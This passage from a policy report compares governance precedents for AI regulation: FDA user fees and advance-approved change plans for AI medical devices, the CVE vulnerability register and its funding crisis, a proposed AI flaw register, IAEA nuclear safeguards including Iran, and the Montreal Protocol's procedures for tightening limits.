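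### Do the fees buy approvals?

Critics say an agency cannot be strict with the companies that pay its staff. In 2022 the journalist Maryanne Demasi asked in the medical journal The BMJ whether drug regulators were "for hire".

The FDA's defence is that the law, not the agency's decisions, determines its income. Companies pay the application fee on submission, whatever the outcome. A formula in the law sets a target for total fee income each year, of which 80 per cent should come from annual fees on approved products. An approval adds a product that pays the annual fee, but because the FDA sets the fees to reach the target, an extra product mainly divides the same total among more products. The agency also refuses many drugs at first. In the first round, it approved 76 per cent of the priority applications it had accepted for review in fiscal 2024 and 68 per cent of the others, according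 to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

This is a good answer to the crude version of the charge, but it does not address the negotiations in which the FDA and the industry agree on fees and performance goals before each renewal. Congress has the final say, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out, but it starts from a text that the industry helped to write. Companies want fast, predictable reviews, so the agency promises to meet those goals. The FDA consults patient and consumer groups in separate meetings. According to FDA minutes, after the latest talks closed, these groups asked the agency to explain the technical content and publish the proposed changes to the law. The agency promised only to consider both requests.

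The law is also meant to keep Congress from using the fees as a reason to cut public funding. The FDA may collect fees only if its general appropriation is at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation, and it must keep spending a minimum amount of public money on drug review. But these minimums are now far below actual funding. The general appropriation was $3.52 billion in fiscal 2025, while the required minimum was $1.59 billion, so Congress could have cut it by more than half without ending the FDA's authority to collect fees.

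### Renewal every five years

The FDA would lose its power to charge fees if Congress did not renew the Act, so the five-year review is hard to postpone. The president signed the last renewal on 30 September 2022, the day the previous one expired. Reviews of the American air-quality limits, by contrast, have run years late, because the old limits stay in force until they are replaced.

Congress has used the renewals to correct flaws in the bargain. At first the FDA could not spend fees on monitoring drugs after approval, but Congress allowed some of this spending in 2002. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it increased the risk of heart attacks, Congress gave the agency power to order further studies and label changes. The 2012 renewal introduced the extra 60 days for new drugs.

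Even the threat of expiry does harm. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), from the biotechnology industry association BIO, says the FDA prepared layoff notices for reviewers when earlier expiry dates came near. Specialists who can earn more in industry may leave before they know whether Congress will renew the law. The law reduces this risk by letting the agency keep enough fee income in reserve for 10 to 14 weeks of work.

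The FDA's current authority to collect these fees ends on 30 September 2027. The agency began preparing for renewal with a public meeting in July 2025, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, and technical talks with the industry had ended by May 2026 (the American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*). The FDA published the draft agreement in August. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, called it the first in thirty years that is shorter, costs less and involves less hiring than the one before. After the midterm elections in November, a senior official still expected Congress to renew the fees, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. The process will have taken more than two years, and the new agreement is supposed to last until 2032.

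Recent events at the FDA show that fee income does not guarantee that an agency can keep or hire staff. In the spring of 2025 the health department, which includes the FDA, announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. It promised to spare the reviewers, but a government-wide hiring freeze was also in force. By the end of September the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of four new reviewer posts meant to cope with a growing workload. Over the same year the agency's unspent income from company fees rose from $297 million to $414 million.

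Lachman Consultants (2026) guess that the staff cuts may be one reason drug fees fell slightly for fiscal 2027, though they also mention a recovery in the number of applications. The staff cuts are a plausible reason because the law lowers fees when the reserve grows too large.

The cuts have had little visible effect so far on whether the FDA finishes reviews on time. It met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024, and was meeting eight of ten for fiscal 2025 when that year ended, with many reviews still open. But these goals measure only speed. In Downing's study, the first safety problem emerged a median of 4.2 years after approval, so any decline in the quality of reviews in 2025 might not show until about 2029. An AI regulator funded by a charge on developers, like New York's new office, would be vulnerable to similar cuts if someone else could freeze its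 hiring.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before significantly changing an approved medical device. This suits a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years. But software that learns from examples can improve whenever new examples arrive, and waiting months for each approval might leave an inferior version in use.

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA approves the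 plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, which Ropes & Gray (2024) considered particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans of adults so that a radiologist can examine the urgent ones first. The approved version detects 92 per cent of bleeds and correctly clears 90 per cent of scans without bleeding. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the program on scans from additional hospitals. Each new version must pass a test on 400 scans with bleeding and 600 without, none from hospitals that supplied training data. The manufacturer has to show with 95 per cent confidence that the program detects more than 90 per cent of bleeds, and the program must correctly clear at least 88 per cent of scans without bleeding.

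A retrained version detects 376 of the 400 bleeds, or 94 per cent. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400) ≈ 0.023

so the true rate probably lies between 91.7 and 96.3 per cent, and the version passes this part of the test. With only 100 such scans, the same 94 per cent would have a margin of almost 5 points and would fail. The size of the test therefore has to be in the plan, along with the pass mark.

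| Proposed change | Result | What the manufacturer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on scans from new hospitals | Detects 94 per cent of bleeds, clears 91 per cent of healthy scans | Release it and record the change |
| The same | Detects 96 per cent, clears 84 per cent | Keep the old version, because there would be too many false alarms |
| Use on children | Outside the plan | Apply to the FDA |

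The manufacturer runs these tests itself, much as Boeing's employees checked Boeing's aircraft, but against limits that the FDA has already approved. Repeated attempts could let an inadequate version pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the manufacturer independently tests ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require the manufacturer to report its failures.

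A plan of this kind is much harder to write for a general-purpose model. The brain-scan program has one task, and experts can agree on the correct answer for every scan, while a chatbot or an agent has no fixed set of uses. Retraining that makes a model better at repairing software may also make it better at breaking into servers, and a test of only the intended change would miss this. Users can also give a model new tools, which may change what it can do without any retraining.

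The method could still be useful for small changes. A regulator might let a developer adjust a model's tone, add languages or strengthen its safeguards, as long as the model's scores on tests for hacking and biological weapons stayed below agreed limits. It could require a new review after a large training run, or when the model gained access to new kinds of tools. But the tests would need their own expiry date, since they can go out of date within months, as METR's did.

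### Should governments license AI models like medicines?

The best argument for copying drug approval is that a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the company bears the consequences of missing evidence. Under the American executive order of June 2026, by contrast, a developer can release its model even if the testers have found a serious danger or have not finished.

An approval rule can also improve tests. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work, and in 1970 the FDA defined an adequate trial. Companies then had to run such trials. Some of the tests that AI regulators lack might appear sooner if developers needed them to release a model. But until those tests exist, a licensing body would have to either refuse models for lack of proof or approve them on weak evidence.

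Medicines are also easier to test than AI models. A company can try a drug on a few hundred volunteers and then a few thousand, with doctors watching for harm, and the pill that goes on sale is chemically the same as the one in the trial. Nobody can run a trial to measure how often a model helps someone start an epidemic. Developers can release a model to selected organisations first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, but they learn little from trusted users about what criminals would do. Like the June order, a licence for public release would not cover developers' internal use of their models.

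Even drug approval misses many safety problems. In Downing's study, 32 per cent of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first of these actions was 4.2 years. Developers may replace a frontier model long before then, so a licensing body would need to start monitoring on the day of release and be able to restrict the model quickly.

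Fees could pay for such a body. The $100 million a year that Jay Obernolte proposed for the US testing centre would cost its five partner companies $20 million each, little more than the fees for four or five drug applications. But hundreds of companies pay fees to the FDA, so losing one hardly affects its income. An AI regulator funded by five companies would need a law that fixed its income for several years, so that no developer could bargain over its share while the regulator was reviewing its model.

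Deadlines would be more dangerous for AI than for medicines, because AI developers compete week by week and would press for short ones. A regulator could accept a 30-day target for most models if it also had the right to extend a review, and if developers could not release a model until its review was over.

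## Software vulnerabilities: a shared register that outgrew its funding

The FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, but the US government alone has funded the world's main register of software flaws since it began in 1999. The register, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), gives each publicly known flaw a number that companies, governments and security tools around the world use to refer to it. Hundreds of organisations assign the numbers, and they are on course to publish five times as many records in 2026 as in 2020. The small federal team that adds details to those records has fallen far behind, and in April 2025 CVE itself came within a day of losing its funding.

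### How a flaw gets its number

In the 1990s, makers of security tools used different names for the same flaws, so a company with two tools could not easily tell whether the tools had found one flaw or two. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed a common list, which started with 321 entries. MITRE still maintains the list, and CISA, the federal cyber security agency, sponsors it.

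A serious flaw from 2021 in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a great many programs, illustrates the steps.

1. **Discovery.** An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found the flaw and privately told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j.
2. **Numbering.** Apache is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may number flaws in its own products, so it could assign CVE-2021-44228 itself. MITRE handles most flaws that no other authority covers.
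3. **Publication.** Apache published a record describing the flaw and the affected versions.
4. **Enrichment.** The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, added a severity score, in this case the maximum of 10, and a list of affected products that computers can read.

Security tools compare such lists with the software a company runs to show what to repair first. A record without these details still has a number, but somebody has to work out by hand whether the vulnerability matters.

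### Hundreds of numberers, one small team

Until 2016 MITRE assigned most numbers itself, and researchers complained of long waits. The programme responded by authorising more organisations to assign them, from a few dozen that year to more than 450 in 2025. Software companies now use their own staff to number the flaws they find in their products, so MITRE doesn't need a new employee for every few hundred extra records.

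Enrichment stayed at NIST. The table gives the number of new CVE records each year, to the nearest thousand. The 2025 figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), and the forecast comes from O'Flaherty's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026).

| Year | New records |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,000 |
| 2021 | 20,000 |
| 2022 | 25,000 |
| 2023 | 29,000 |
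| 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 48,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 96,000 |

NIST (2026) reports a 263 per cent increase between 2020 and 2025. The yearly counts show an increase of about 163 per cent, so NIST seems to have given the 2025 count as a percentage of the 2020 count.

In February 2024 the NVD almost stopped enriching new records. NIST blamed the growing volume and a change in support from other agencies. It hired a contractor that spring and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed that deadline. In 2025 its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year but still about 6,000 fewer than arrived.

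On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record in its National Vulnerability Database. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that NIST classes as critical. It marked backlogged records from before March 2026 as "Not Scheduled", though users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day, "Our ability to keep up is just not there". In August the agency asked the public how to modernise the database (Edwards (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*).

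The priorities are sensible, but NIST concedes that they may miss some dangerous flaws. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. The submitter is often the maker of the faulty product and so has a reason to call the flaw minor, as Boeing did with its flight software. Other records arrive with no score. IT Pro's *Security experts claim the CVE Program isn't up to scratch anymore* cites research by the software company Sonatype, which found that 64 per cent of 1,552 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 lacked a severity score.

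The numbering of vulnerabilities could grow with demand because each new authority brought its own staff. But those authorities could also publish incomplete records and leave the rest to NIST, so this growth made the shortage of analysts worse. The CVE programme could pass more of the work back by rejecting records that omit the affected versions of a product, which its manufacturer knows better than a federal analyst does. Bob Lord, a member of the programme's board, has proposed strict checks of this kind at submission. Severity scores would still need an independent check, but NIST could limit this to a random sample, much as the regulator in Gujarat repeated some of its auditors' measurements.

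### The funding crisis of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE board that its federal contract would expire the next day. Katie Noble, an Intel director who sits on the board, later said that its members had not known of any contractual dispute, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026). In its letter, MITRE predicted that national vulnerability databases, security tools and the handling of cyber-attacks would deteriorate if the service stopped.

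CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. It later attributed the episode to contract administration rather than a shortage of money. That may be true, but users around the world still had only a day's notice. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had already investigated the programme in 2018 and urged the government to replace its contract-based funding with a dedicated budget line.

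On 16 April a group that included CVE board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that wants to run the programme on grants, sponsorship and donations. That month a Luxembourg security centre presented the Global CVE Allocation System, which lets organisations create records without going through the American programme. On 13 May the EU's cyber security agency launched a European Vulnerability Database, which EU law already required but the scare hastened. Hans de Vries, a former head of the Dutch cyber security centre, said member states had realised they "cannot build on one contract alone".

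The European database automatically imports CVE data, so it would have lost its main source if MITRE had stopped running the CVE program. But it would still have given Europe trained staff and working software to start again with.

### Who pays and who decides now

Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reported in September 2025 that CISA was considering more varied sources of funding. A year later, the federal government still paid for the whole programme and MITRE still ran it. The programme's annual budget is not public, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out, so outsiders cannot judge how much another funder would have to provide.

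According to the security company runZero, CISA holds 3 of the 24 seats on the CVE board and has no power to appoint the others, though it has more influence than three votes would suggest because it pays for the whole programme. A proposed amendment to the annual defence bill would write CISA's role into law, give it a formal say in who joins the board and limit its power to remove members (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). It would also require CISA and NIST to write a ten-year modernisation plan. CISA officials have warned Congress against rules that would stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). That is a reasonable objection to a ten-year plan, since the number of records is set to double between 2025 and 2026. But the law could guarantee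 the programme's existence and budget and let the board decide the format of its records.

CISA argues that it should continue to lead the programme because private owners would have conflicts of interest. Doubts about its capacity have grown with its budget cuts, and in October 2026 the official who ran its vulnerability response announced that she was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). In September CISA published a plan to improve the records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, quotes several specialists who support the plan's aims but doubt its substance. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, said it would do nothing about the growing share of new records that do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form. Caitlin Condon of the security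 firm VulnCheck complained that the programme could already measure much of its performance but does not publish the figures.

### What AI did to the workload

AI systems can now search code for flaws much faster than people. GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software, counted about 5,200 private vulnerability reports in the first 24 days of March 2026, eight times the historical norm. Madison Ficorilli, a security manager there, said preparing CVE data for use now takes five to eight times as long because so much of the data is poor.

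Forecasters have not kept up either. Before the year's new AI models had shown their effect, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco predicted 70,135 new records for 2026, which was then a high estimate. The programme had passed 67,000 by mid-September. The newer forecast of 96,000 assumes little more than the year's pace so far, about 1,800 records a week, so it too will be low if discovery speeds up again. If NIST had kept trying to enrich every record while working at its 2025 rate, its backlog would have grown by 54,000 in a single year.

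More reports can improve security, because when a friendly researcher finds a flaw first, the software's maker can fix it before a criminal uses it. But somebody has to check the report, write the fix and persuade users to install it, and AI has not yet sped up all of these steps equally.

### Gold Eagle

In mid-July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the June executive order had called for. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Defense Department. It will use frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws, and it also accepts outside reports (CyberScoop (2026), *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). The software checks these reports and removes duplicates (Jamison (2026), *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Those that qualify become cases in VINCE, an existing platform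 where researchers and software makers privately agree on a repair before publishing the flaw. Carnegie Mellon University used to host that platform, but CISA has hosted its successor since 17 September (French (2026), *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

If five researchers use similar models on the same program, they may send its volunteer maintainer the same flaw five times. A clearinghouse that merged those reports would save a lot of work. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, sees "real value" in that, provided the government does it well. She also doubts that Carnegie Mellon has enough analysts to coordinate the repairs, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The White House said that Gold Eagle would use the government's existing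 powers and resources, so the backlog may just move from the maintainers to the analysts.

Participation is voluntary, and most researchers will probably continue to report flaws directly to the software's maker. IBM, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have started or joined similar projects. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the job well and the government should rebuild CISA instead. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also favours decentralised disclosure, and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations direct access to Mythos. But under Glasswing, an AI company decides who can defend themselves first. By July the government was reportedly using Gold Eagle to make that decision itself, although the White House called participation voluntary (Constantin,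 *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026).

Gold Eagle rests on an executive order, so a later president could close it without asking Congress.

The clearinghouse filters reports before publication, but every genuine flaw that gets through still needs a CVE record and someone to enrich it. So even if the clearinghouse works perfectly, it will not empty the NVD's queue.

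### One payer or several registers?

The 2025 crisis is a good but qualified argument against relying on one payer. The US government had paid for CVE for a quarter of a century, and the money never ran out. The NVD had support from several agencies and still developed a backlog, which NIST attributed partly to a change in that support. A contract that required a year's notice before it ended would have prevented most of the alarm in April 2025 at almost no cost. A reserve like the one that lets the FDA keep reviewing drugs for some weeks without new fees would have done the same.

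Rival registers would protect users if any one of them failed, but they would bring back the confusion of the 1990s. Suppose two registers each record 96,000 flaws a year under their own numbers, and a conversion list matches 98 per cent correctly. The other 1,920 flaws would be mismatched or missing. A bank using one register might then wrongly believe it had repaired a flaw that its software supplier had reported under the other register's number. With five registers there would be ten pairs to keep consistent. Moira Bergin, who works for the House subcommittee on cyber security, described the result as "fragmentation, which leads to inefficiency, which leads to less security".

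The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a compromise in which several governments, philanthropies and companies would pay for one Global Vulnerability Catalog. The catalog would assign the numbers and keep the basic records. Each country or region could run its own services on top of it, such as severity scores or warnings to hospitals. If one country's service failed, the common numbers would stay intact.

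Broadening the group of funders is the most convincing of the proposals, but it would be hard to do. The CVE Foundation says MITRE's rules restrict it to federal money, so a broader group would need a different operator or different rules. Each government might also wait for the others to pay. Software companies that contributed would be funding a list of flaws in their own products, which would give them a reason to prefer lenient rules.

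### A register of flaws in AI systems

A bill in the House of Representatives would start a similar register for AI. Deborah Ross, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9333 on 18 June 2026 with a Republican and another Democrat (U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026)). It would direct NIST, in consultation with CISA, to set up a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking flaws in AI systems, with a national database either newly built or adapted from an existing one (PolicySoup's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 a week later. Like the bill on the testing centre, it faces a deadline of 3 January 2027.

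NIST would first have to convene companies, researchers and civil society groups to agree on definitions. The committee's text (House Science Committee, 2026) lists vulnerabilities, failure modes and accidents among the terms to define. The register could therefore combine elements similar to CVE and NASA's collection of aviation mishaps. These need different rules because a vulnerability report should identify the product precisely, while a person who reports an accident may need anonymity.

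The CVE programme already assigns numbers to some flaws in AI products, when they resemble ordinary software faults. Faulty behaviour in a model is harder to record. A flaw in Log4j was present in certain versions and absent from others, but a model may give a dangerous answer in 3 attempts out of 100. Its developer may also change the model without changing its name. Retraining can make the answer rarer without eliminating it, so the register's maintainers could not just mark the flaw "fixed". Two models from different companies might also fail in the same way, and the maintainers would need a rule for whether to count one flaw or two.

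The history of CVE suggests letting developers number and describe flaws in their own models from the start. They would have to record a few details, such as the exact version and how often the failure occurred in a stated number of attempts. Outside researchers would need another way to get a number in case a developer denied that a flaw existed. NIST's staff could then settle disputes and check a sample of records. Expecting them to analyse every report would be risky, because NIST has already stopped trying to complete its existing database of software vulnerabilities.

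## Two treaty systems: nuclear inspection and the protection of the ozone layer

A register of AI flaws contains only what people choose to report. A treaty that limits a technology also needs a way to catch governments that report falsely or not at all. Two treaty systems have decades of experience with this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

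Secret production surprised officials in both treaty systems. The IAEA learned in 1991 that Iraq had a large hidden nuclear programme. It then took six years to agree on stronger inspections, which dozens of countries still have not accepted. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten a limit for everybody in about a year, and scientists can look for cheating without entering the country.

### What nuclear inspectors check

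Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA "safeguards" on all their nuclear material. Each country declares its facilities and stocks, and inspectors check the declaration by counting and weighing items, taking samples, sealing containers and reviewing camera recordings. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 countries, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

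Most of this work supports a simple piece of bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 100 kg, takes in 800 kg and ships 795 kg. It should have 105 kg left, but inspectors measure 103 kg, so 2 kg are unaccounted for. At such plants the expected measurement error is about 1 per cent of the material passing through, or 8 kg here, so measurement error alone could explain the 2 kg gap.

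The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a bomb. The expected error in measuring a plant's plutonium can be just as large, and at a plant ten times the size it would be 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras, which can show that nobody opened a store even when the scales are not accurate enough to prove that no plutonium is missing.

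In the early 2020s the agency did all this with a regular safeguards budget of about €150 million a year and nearly 900 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors. That budget is only about twice the apparent budget of Britain's AI institute. Member countries decide the total and pay assessed shares of it. They held it flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, although the amount of material to inspect kept growing.

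### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country. With help from foreign intelligence services and a defector, inspectors discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not entered because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

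Accounting can reveal that declared nuclear material has gone missing, but it can't reveal material and equipment that a country never declared.

The IAEA already had a legal right to request "special inspections" of other places. In 1993 it requested one in North Korea, after laboratory samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency also began a reform called Programme 93+2, which it hoped to finish within two years. By 1995 it had introduced the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as wiping surfaces to collect microscopic traces of uranium. The measures that needed new legal authority took until May 1997, when the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol.

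A country that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, research on nuclear fuel that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit undeclared buildings, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take samples elsewhere in the country to look for hidden activities.

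Each country has to accept the protocol separately. By 30 June 2025, 28 years after the board approved the model, 144 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Having a protocol affects what inspectors can conclude. In its summary for 2024, the IAEA stated that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 countries, all of which had a protocol. For another 61 countries with a protocol, it had not finished looking for undeclared activities, so it could conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

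The protocol has two weaknesses as a model for AI. It came six years after the failure that prompted it, and a government with something to hide has a strong reason not to sign it.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily for some years and stopped in February 2021. Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops that month, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not know how many centrifuges the country has. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), a report to its board, describes what happened after that.

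On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in September, and by 19 November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran cancelled the September agreement a day later. Further American and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 stopped inspections altogether.

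An interim peace accord in June 2026 did not settle whether inspectors would have access to Iran's nuclear sites. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, read the accord as giving inspectors access, although an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to admit them. Inspectors returned to the undamaged power plant at Bushehr that month. As of November, Bushehr was the only site they had visited in the previous quarter, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

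The most worrying gap is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the part that sustains a nuclear explosion. The Iranian stock contains up to

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg

of it, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Under normal practice, inspectors verify such material every month. By November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

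Satellite images showed regular traffic near a tunnel at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. The agency also did not know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant, according to its confidential report, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began.

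On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such step in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was reportedly 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. The board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement 15 months earlier. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the resolution's four Western sponsors described the delay as patience with Iran. One of them, the United States, had bombed the sites that it now wanted inspectors to visit. Iran replied that any non-compliance resulted from the attacks on its facilities, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

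Until June 2025 the inspection system gave the world a precise account of Iran's declared uranium, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The safeguards agreement also remains legally in force. It would be unfair to blame the inspection system for a war, but the IAEA cannot force its way into a country, and its information goes out of date as soon as it loses access. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009, and *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return among the IAEA's aims.

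### How the ozone treaty changes its limits

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy ozone. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers had not yet settled its cause when negotiators met in Montreal in 1987. The original Montreal Protocol therefore required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels, and made it easy to tighten the limits later.

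Members can revise the Montreal Protocol by adjustment, which changes the limits or dates for chemicals already on its list, or by amendment, which can add new chemicals or change the treaty in other ways.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the meeting | Six months | Six months |
| Vote, if consensus fails | Two-thirds of members voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest | Two-thirds of members voting |
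| Whom it binds | Every member | Only members that ratify it |
| When it takes effect | Normally six months after official notice | After enough countries ratify it, usually 20 |

Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, adjustments must draw on the treaty's scientific and technical assessments. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that these decisions "shall be binding on all Parties", so a government that loses the vote has to comply or leave the treaty. Many other treaties let a country reject a change.

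A meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992 produced both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996 and, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, bound all members from September 1993. The amendment extended the treaty to other chemicals, including the pesticide methyl bromide. It took effect nine months after the adjustment, and only for countries that had ratified it.

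Some adjustments are tiny. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 members replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that limits HCFCs, a less harmful substitute for CFCs. In many countries, making the same change by amendment would have required a vote in parliament.

Members have adjusted the treaty at seven meetings since 1990 and have never needed the two-thirds vote. The possibility of a vote probably helps them reach consensus, because a country that holds out cannot be sure of stopping the change. Amendments are much slower. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali to extend the treaty to HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. The United States, which had supported the change, did not ratify it until 2022.

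Three expert panels supply the evidence, covering atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of replacing each chemical. The panels must report at least every four years, and the technology panel reports every year. Many of the technology panel's members come from industry, so they know which substitutes work but may also have an interest in what the panel concludes. The UN's new scientific panel on AI will assess evidence too, but no treaty lets governments turn its findings into binding limits.

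The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to meet most limits. Since 1991, a Multilateral Fund has also paid their additional costs of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. China and India joined the treaty only after governments had agreed to create the fund. Rich countries finance it, but rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that spends the money. The fund has provided more than $4 billion. The treaty also bans trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed outside would have lost suppliers and customers.

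Every country has now joined the treaty, and members have phased out almost 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances on the list. In its 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific panel projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would return to its 1980 state around 2066.

### The hidden emissions of CFC-11

After 2006, countries reported almost no production of CFC-11, which was used mainly to make insulating foam. The last legal deadline for ending production passed in 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had nevertheless risen.

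Scientists worked out CFC-11 emissions from air samples collected at remote stations around the world. The atmosphere contained about 5.2 million tonnes of the gas, and natural processes destroy about one part in 52 each year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes that year, somebody must have released about 70,000 tonnes. The calculation resembles the IAEA's balance for a plutonium plant, but covers the whole atmosphere.

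Some emissions were expected because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades. But the global total was steady at about 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012, then rose by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000). Leaks from old products could not easily explain this rise, so the researchers suspected new production.

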